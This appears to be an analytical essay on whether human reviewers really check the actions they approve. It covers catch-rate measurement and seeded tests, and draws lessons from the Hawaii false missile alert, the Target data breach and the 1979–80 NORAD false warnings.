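Approvals alone don't show whether reviewers check what they approve. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, proposes that banks should have to demonstrate that their reviewers do. It sorts AI agents into tiers of autonomy. In the tier called T2, a person approves every material action. An agent qualifies for T2 only if the log shows that reviewers take time and sometimes edit or reject proposals. If the log shows reflexive acceptance, the bank would have to classify the agent one tier higher, among agents that act on their own and ask for help when they need it, regardless of its settings.

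The draft lists several kinds of evidence but reports no results from using them. Each has a characteristic weakness.

| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Decision time | Releases too fast for anyone to have read the card | A card left open during a coffee break looks carefully studied |
| Edit rate | Whether reviewers change anything | A reviewer may polish the wording and leave the error |
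| Rejection rate | Reviewers who never reject what their colleagues do | Rejecting at random satisfies any target |
| Sampled re-review | Wrong proposals among those released | The second reviewer may share the first one's blind spots |
| Seeded tests | The catch rate on known errors | Only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant |

Decision time should run from the moment the reviewer opens the card, because the time before that isn't spent checking. The share of releases that took less time than a fast reader needs to read the card is more useful than the average decision time, which a single interruption can distort. If nine releases take 2 seconds each and the tenth takes 282 because the phone rang, the average is 30 seconds.

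Rejection rates are more informative when several reviewers receive similar proposals. If a reviewer's colleagues reject 3% of proposals and she judges as they do, she has about a 5% chance of approving 100 in a row and a 0.2% chance of approving 200. A manager who finds such a run has good reason to ask about it, although the colleagues' rejections may be wrong.

Sampled re-review estimates the catch rate without deceiving anyone. A second person, with more time and other sources of evidence, judges a random sample of the proposals that reviewers released, along with the ones they rejected. Suppose a team releases 970 of 1,000 proposals and rejects 30. The second person finds that 12 of the 30 rejected proposals were wrong, as were 4 of 200 sampled releases, or 2%. That suggests about 19 wrong proposals among the 970 released, so the reviewers caught 12 of roughly 31, a catch rate of about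 38%. Because the sample contains only 4 wrong releases, the 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong releases runs from about 0.5% to 5%, and the catch rate could be anywhere from 20% to 69%.

Seeded tests measure the catch rate directly, provided that software blocks the planted action even if the reviewer approves it. Small teams may struggle to get a precise estimate from them. If a reviewer catches 2 of 20 planted actions, the observed rate is 10%, but the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 32%. A reviewer with a true catch rate of 32% would still catch 2 or fewer in about one of every forty such series, and one with a true rate of 1% would catch 2 or more about as rarely.

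| Caught | Seeded tests | Observed catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 10% | 1% to 32% |
| 10 | 100 | 10% | 5% to 18% |
| 20 | 200 | 10% | 6% to 15% |
| 50 | 500 | 10% | 7.5% to 13% |

In the earlier cost example, the release step broke even at a catch rate of 30%. If a reviewer catches 2 of 20 tests, her true catch rate could still be about that high, but catching 10 of 100 would rule it out. If she receives 27 proposals an hour and the organization plants one test in every 200, she sees about one test a day, so 20 tests take a month and 100 take about five. The software, the workload and her habits will all change during that time.

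Planting more tests would speed this up, but it would also change what the organization is measuring. If the software errs once in 1,000 proposals, planting one wrong proposal in every 200 makes wrong proposals six times as common. Reviewers may well become more suspicious, so their catch rate in the tests would be higher than it was before the planting began. An employer might welcome the better checking, but would have to continue the tests for it to last.

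Alongside the catch rate, the organization should count how many good proposals each reviewer rejects over the same period. It should also plant several kinds of error. Cigna, for example, could have put into a doctor's batch some denials that plainly contradicted its own coverage policy and others that only the patient's record would show to be wrong. A doctor who read the codes could catch the first kind. If no doctor ever caught the second kind, the fault would lie with the screen rather than the doctors.

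Testing each reviewer with 20 seeded errors would show, in about a month, whether a team with a middling average catch rate includes some reviewers who never check. A reviewer who catches all 20 very probably has a true catch rate above 83%, and one who catches none very probably has a rate below 17%. Distinguishing a reviewer who catches 10% of errors from one who catches 30% takes far longer, and many organizations will never have enough tests.

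## Case reports of staged responses that failed or were stopped

When there are too few seeded tests, a serious failure can still be informative, because investigators reconstruct what one reviewer saw and how long the decision took. Inquiries have done this for a false missile alert in Hawaii, a data theft at the retailer Target, and several false warnings of a Soviet attack.

### A missile alert in Hawaii, 2018

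The Hawaii Emergency Management Agency can send a warning to phones, televisions and radios across the state. By late 2017 it had a checklist for a ballistic missile attack and drilled it regularly. The alert was stored as a prewritten template, so a warning officer only had to pick it from a menu and confirm. In drills, the officers pretended to sound the sirens and call the counties but used the alert software, choosing a test message that stayed inside the system.

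The night supervisor at Hawaii's emergency management agency ran an unannounced drill at the change of shift on 13 January 2018. The day supervisor thought it was meant for the outgoing crew and was not in the room to supervise. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) gives the timeline that staff of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US broadcasters and phone networks, compiled within weeks.

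| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:05 | The night supervisor phones the day crew, posing as US Pacific Command, and plays a recording |
| 8:07 | A warning officer picks the live alert, and clicks "yes" at the prompt |
| 8:08 | The officer's own phone sounds the alert |
| 8:09 | The agency's director tells the governor that the alert is false |
| 8:12 | The agency cancels further transmission |
| 8:20 | It posts a correction on Facebook and Twitter |
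| 8:27 | Staff meet to discuss sending a correction to phones and broadcasters |
| 8:30 | They call the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) about which type of message to use |
| 8:31 | An official logs in to write the correction |
| 8:45 | The correction goes out |

The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but the supervisor had also included "this is not a drill", a line from the script for a real attack. The officer later wrote that they had heard only that line and believed a missile was coming. Wiley could not judge whether this was true, because the officer refused to speak to the FCC. The commission accepted the officer's account in its final report, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*.

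Which safeguard would have worked depends on whether the officer picked the wrong line of the menu or believed the missile was real. The prompt read "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" for both tests and live alerts and did not show the text of the message, so it would not have helped an officer who had picked the wrong line. Oliveira (2018), in the state's inquiry, *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018*, recommends a prompt that names the action, such as a "Real World Ballistic Missile Alert". That would catch a wrong menu choice, but an officer who believed the missile was real would still have clicked "yes".

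A second person would have stopped the alert in either case, since the other officers in the room knew it was a drill. McGinnis (2018) draws the same conclusion in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, the FCC's testimony to a Senate hearing. But this safeguard depends on the others hearing the recording correctly. If the supervisor had left out the word "exercise", two officers listening to the same loudspeaker would probably have made the same mistake. Pacific Command already knew that nobody had launched anything, so calling it back would have given them independent information, but the call would also have used up some of the few minutes that people need to find shelter.

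Nobody further along could have caught the error. McGinnis reports that the phone companies passed the alert on within seconds and that neither alert system lets them question a message.

On the day of the alert, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency (2018) blamed human error. Oliveira also blames weak management controls and poor software design. The agency had switched to new alert software only a month earlier, and many of its staff considered the training inadequate. Colleagues had worried about the officer who sent the alert for more than ten years, and said the officer had confused drills with real events at least twice before. The agency dismissed the officer, but its own procedure had allowed one person to alert the whole state alone.

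The agency took 38 minutes to correct the alert, although its staff knew within about one minute that it was false. For the next 19 minutes they phoned officials, counties and broadcasters while calls from the public jammed their lines. They then spent four minutes choosing a message type and consulting FEMA. The consultation lasted 45 seconds, and Oliveira found that the agency had not needed FEMA's approval. Writing and sending the correction took another 14 minutes, whereas the agency had written and discussed the original alert in advance.

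When the officer did not respond, a colleague took over the officer's mouse and sent the agency's cancel command. This stopped the alert from reaching phones that had not yet received it. People who had already received it saw no change, and many probably took the silence as confirmation.

According to Wiley, the agency had not anticipated that it might issue a false alert, but Oliveira found that its planning staff had already identified the need for an "all clear" message. He concludes that acting on this would have prevented the delay. Afterwards, the agency wrote a correction template and began requiring two officers to validate every alert and test. It also promised supervisors advance notice of drills and asked its software supplier to separate tests more clearly from live alerts.

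The correction could not undo all the effects of the false alarm. At the hearing, published as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (2025), Representative Colleen Hanabusa said that sirens had gone off at Pearl Harbor and that workers had fled the base. Fowlkes (2018), in *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings*, warned that the false alarm had damaged the credibility of alerts in general, which could lead to deaths in a real emergency.

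### Unanswered alerts at Target, 2013

At Target, the software raised the alarm and no one acted on it. *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), by the Senate Commerce Committee's majority staff, reconstructs the theft from press reports and the work of outside security experts. Target had not then finished its own investigation, so the details below are less certain than those from Hawaii.

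| Date in 2013 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November | Attackers enter Target's network, reportedly with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor |
| 15–28 November | They install software that copies card data on a small number of cash registers |
| About 28 November | Target's Symantec antivirus software detects malicious behavior involving one of its servers |
| 30 November | Most registers are infected, and the attackers install a program on the server to send the data out. FireEye, Target's intrusion detection software, sends urgent alerts |
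| 2–3 December | Data begins to leave. The attackers update their program twice, and FireEye sends an alert each time |
| 12 December | The Justice Department contacts Target about the theft |
| 15 December | Target removes most of the malware |

The thieves took data from about 40 million payment cards and personal details of up to 70 million customers.

FireEye could delete malware automatically, which would have been a pre-authorized action. Bloomberg cited two people who had audited FireEye's role as saying that Target's security team had turned that function off before the attack. That left the response to whoever read the alerts, and the staff report says the team did not react. It does not say whether the alert included a button to delete the file, so this may not have been a one-click release. But it had the weakness of every consent design, since the malware stayed on the server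 while nobody responded.

Staff had enough time to respond, since at least one full day passed between the first FireEye alert and the first data leaving the network. A veto design with a 24-hour window would have deleted the program by the end of 1 December, before the theft began, while giving staff a full day to stop the deletion if the match was false.

Target may have had a good reason for not allowing automatic deletion. *Target ignored its own warning system* (2014) reports that two security experts told Reuters that the vast majority of FireEye's customers switched the function off. It was known for wrongly flagging legitimate data, which could halt a company's email and web traffic. A veto window protects against such mistakes only if somebody reads the alerts. Target's team ignored them, so a one-day window would only have delayed the deletion of harmless files.

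The alert had the generic name "malware.binary", and the Senate staff suggest that Target's team might have mistaken it for a false positive if the system raised many alarms. They do not report how many it raised, which makes it hard to judge the team. Ignoring one of three alerts in a week is negligent, but the queue and signal detection models predict that a team will miss one in several thousand. At the retailer Neiman Marcus, staff reportedly ignored almost 60,000 alarms they believed were false.

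Target's Symantec software had also flagged the same server two days earlier. If each product wrongly flagged one server in a hundred in a given week (an invented figure) and their mistakes were independent, both would wrongly flag about one server in 10,000. Products that look for similar signs will make some of the same mistakes, so the real rate would be higher, but a rule that acts automatically only when both agree would still cause far fewer interruptions than FireEye's function alone. A cautious version could page a manager after an hour without an answer and disconnect the server only if the manager did not answer either.

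Deleting the program might not have ended the attack. The software on the cash registers would have kept copying cards, and the attackers, who had already replaced their program twice, could have tried again. The Senate staff say only that deletion might have blocked the program's effect. Even a late response would have helped, because the attackers moved the data out over about two weeks and FireEye had reportedly decoded the addresses of the servers where it was stored.

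### False warnings of a Soviet attack, 1979 and 1980

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado combined satellite and radar data and sent the results to the command post of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the US bombers and land-based missiles, and to the Pentagon's main and backup command centers. When a warning appeared, the duty officers held a phone conference. If they could not dismiss the warning, they moved to a second conference with more senior officers, which also triggered steps to protect aircraft and commanders. A third conference would bring in the president.

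*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators, describes a false alert on 3 June 1980. At about 2:26 a.m. Washington time, the display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading toward the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty officers called NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. Even so, the duty controller sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines.

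The display then cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed on board. After a while the display showed land-based missiles on the way, and the Pentagon's display showed missiles from submarines. The Pentagon's duty officer called the second, more senior conference, mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat, but calling it automatically started other preparations. A flying command post for US forces in the Pacific got ready to leave and took off after NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no attack.

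The officers had three reasons to disbelieve their screens. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the numbers differed between command posts. The officers knew the first because the satellites, and the radar that watched for submarine missiles, sent data directly to all four posts as well as through NORAD. Officers at a post that received only NORAD's summary would have had much less evidence.

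A faulty chip had caused the warning. To check that its communication lines worked, NORAD constantly sent the other posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. Changing a single digit was therefore enough to turn the test message into a warning, much as Hawaii's test alert was one menu line away from the live one.

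Three days later, NORAD reran its system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the fault recurred. Strategic Air Command crews started their engines again. The White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, records that the national airborne command post, the plane from which the president could command, did not move.

An earlier false warning, on 9 November 1979, also came from a test. Someone accidentally fed simulated data into NORAD's live computers. Analysts saw what looked like hundreds of Soviet missiles, according to UPI (2019). The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified records, says the warning woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, who was about to call the president when NORAD found the mistake. Accounts of these incidents differ on details, as the research website Russian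 Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023) notes in its reconstruction of June 1980.

Comparing a summary with its sensor data would not expose an error in which a working sensor misidentifies a real object. On 3 October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon detected a spent rocket body falling from orbit and reported it as a submarine missile. Only a different kind of sensor could have exposed the error. Satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor and would have found none. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* probably describes the same false alarm. William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, learned by phone of a reported launch off Oregon and later told Brzezinski that he had wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

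### Preparations that others can see

Hart and Goldwater defend the order to start the engines because bombers on the ground have only minutes to escape an attack, the order did not send them anywhere, and many more decisions would have had to follow before any US attack. On this view, nobody came close to starting a nuclear war. But in 1985 testimony, the government's auditor, the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), said US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both views can be right, because the senators were writing about the release of weapons, while the auditors were describing what forces do before it.

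In the laptop case, a proposal is only a row in a database until the analyst clicks. Preparing bombers, however, involves crews running to aircraft and starting engines on dozens of runways, and an adversary's radar can detect a command plane taking off. Soviet officers who saw this without knowing about the chip could have thought the United States was preparing to strike, and they might have readied their own forces. American sensors would then have detected real Soviet activity, which would have seemed to confirm the false warning.

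The record does not show that this loop began. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) documents Soviet diplomatic reactions to the false warnings, but Moscow could have learned of them from newspapers. The break-even calculation for a release step still leaves out the risk of such a loop, because it assumes that a proposal the reviewer rejects does no harm beyond the delay.

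After June 1980, Strategic Air Command began requiring the duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with data coming directly from the sensors before sending crews to their aircraft. There was now a check before staging as well as before release. The check left the bombers less time to escape, which is reasonable if the comparison takes seconds. NORAD also removed missile counts from the line-checking message and installed a display that let its own officers see, for the first time, what it was sending to the other posts.

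None of these fixes addresses another problem that Hart and Goldwater raise, which is whether the officers could have recognized a real attack that began amid stray data. They noticed confusion in the command posts after everyone had decided that the data was wrong. A crew that has just dismissed two false warnings has good statistical reasons to doubt a third.

### What the outcomes depended on

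| | Hawaii | Target | June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was ready | The alert text and the means to send it | Automatic deletion, switched off | Bomber crews, command planes, conference procedures |
| What the person saw | A contradictory recording, then a generic prompt | Urgent alerts with a generic name | Missile counts that changed erratically |
| Time to decide | A few minutes at most | At least a day before data left | A few minutes |
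| Independent information | Colleagues and Pacific Command, not consulted | An antivirus alert on the same server, not acted on | Direct sensor data, compared at once |
| Could people undo the action? | Only partly, by a correction | Stolen data was gone for good | Yes for the preparations, no for a launch |
| Prepared way back | None that reached people already alerted | None needed, as no response ran | Crews could stand down, but one plane took off anyway |

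The time available does not explain these outcomes. Target had the most time and did the least with it, while the officers in 1980 reached the right answer within minutes. Independent information existed in all three cases, but only the 1980 officers had it on their screens without asking for it. Procedure also required those officers to call one another. To check in Hawaii, one officer would have had to interrupt an urgent checklist and question the instruction that had started it.

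### Staging the reversal

Hawaii's agency had set up the alert so that one person could send it in seconds, but had prepared nothing for retracting it. A designer can avoid this by staging the reversal along with the action, which means writing the text or command in advance, giving someone the authority to send it beforehand, and using the same channel as the action. McGinnis recommends that other alerting agencies also use the same channel, because a tweet does not reach everyone who received the alert to take shelter on their phone.

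Extending the earlier cost example shows how much this can be worth. In that example, 20 of 1,000 proposals were wrong, and each did $10,000 of damage. Suppose $2,000 of that happens at once and the rest builds up at $200 a minute over the 40 minutes it takes to undo the action.

| | Wrong actions that run | Damage from each | Total damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate 10%, undone after 40 minutes | 18 | $10,000 | $180,000 |
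| Catch rate 30%, undone after 40 minutes | 14 | $10,000 | $140,000 |
| Catch rate 10%, undone after 5 minutes | 18 | $3,000 | $54,000 |

Tripling the catch rate saves $40,000, and the faster reversal saves $126,000. Faster reversal also weakens the case for having a release step. In the earlier example, that step cost $60,000, counting delays and rejected good proposals. With a five-minute reversal, even a perfect reviewer would prevent only $60,000 of damage, so the step would at best break even.

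Quarantining a suspect file instead of deleting it, as Defender for Endpoint does, may help with the problem at Target. A false match then does much less harm, so a company has less reason to switch the automatic response off.

The five minutes include the time it takes someone to notice the mistake. In Hawaii this took about a minute, because the officer's own phone sounded. Target learned of its breach from the Justice Department 12 days after the first FireEye alert, and the wrong deletion of a rarely used file could go unnoticed for just as long. A staged reversal therefore needs a quick way to reveal errors, such as a message to the affected machine's owner.

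A reversal can also be wrong. An "all clear" sent during a real attack would bring people out of shelter, which could kill far more people than a false alarm would. The agency's rule that two officers must validate each alert should therefore cover corrections too, even though it makes them slower. Reversals also need drills. The Pacific command plane took off after the all-clear because a step already under way continued on its own, so whoever writes the reversal has to list everything the action starts.

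Some actions, such as launching a missile strike or copying data, cannot be undone. For these, designers can divide the preparation into reversible steps and put the independent check before the first irreversible one. Strategic Air Command's procedure had roughly this form, since crews could start engines on a doubtful warning and switch them off again.

### What a few bad days can measure

Like the public reports of damaged files, these cases are on record because something went wrong. They show how a confirmation prompt can fail, but not how often, and adding more such cases would not change that.

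According to the Hawaii inquiry, the agency had successfully run the missile checklist 26 times before the false alert. One failure in 27 is about 4%, with a 95% interval from 0.1% to 19%. The true rate for such agencies is probably much lower, because anyone looking for a case to study would have picked Hawaii for its failure and passed over agencies that ran as many drills without one.

For the missile warnings, Hart and Goldwater also count the occasions when things went right, which are reported less often than failures. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, officers held 147 conferences about detections that might have threatened North America, in addition to 3,703 routine ones. Four warnings in 1979 and 1980 reached the second conference, and none has ever reached the third. This is good evidence that the officers did not escalate lightly.

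This record is weaker evidence about how people handle the rare, convincing warning. If officers had a 2% chance of wrongly escalating each of the 147 conferences to the president, they would still make no mistakes about 5% of the time. At roughly 100 such conferences a year, that 2% chance would mean about two false calls to the president annually. The four serious warnings are even weaker evidence. If people mishandled half of all such warnings, they would still get four in a row right about 6% of the time. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, advised Carter to be prepared for another false alert but said that "human safeguards" would prevent a crisis. He may well have been right, but four cases were too few to prove it.

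Organizations can improve on this by recording errors whether or not they make the news. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no record of messages corrupted by its own equipment, although its spokesmen thought this happened two or three times a year. After the Hawaii alert, the FCC (2018) adopted rules that require reports of false alerts. Fowlkes reports a total of more than 35,000 wireless alerts in about five years. With both numbers, the commission can calculate how often a false alert gets through. To learn how much the prompt helps, it would also need reports of the false alerts that officers stopped there.
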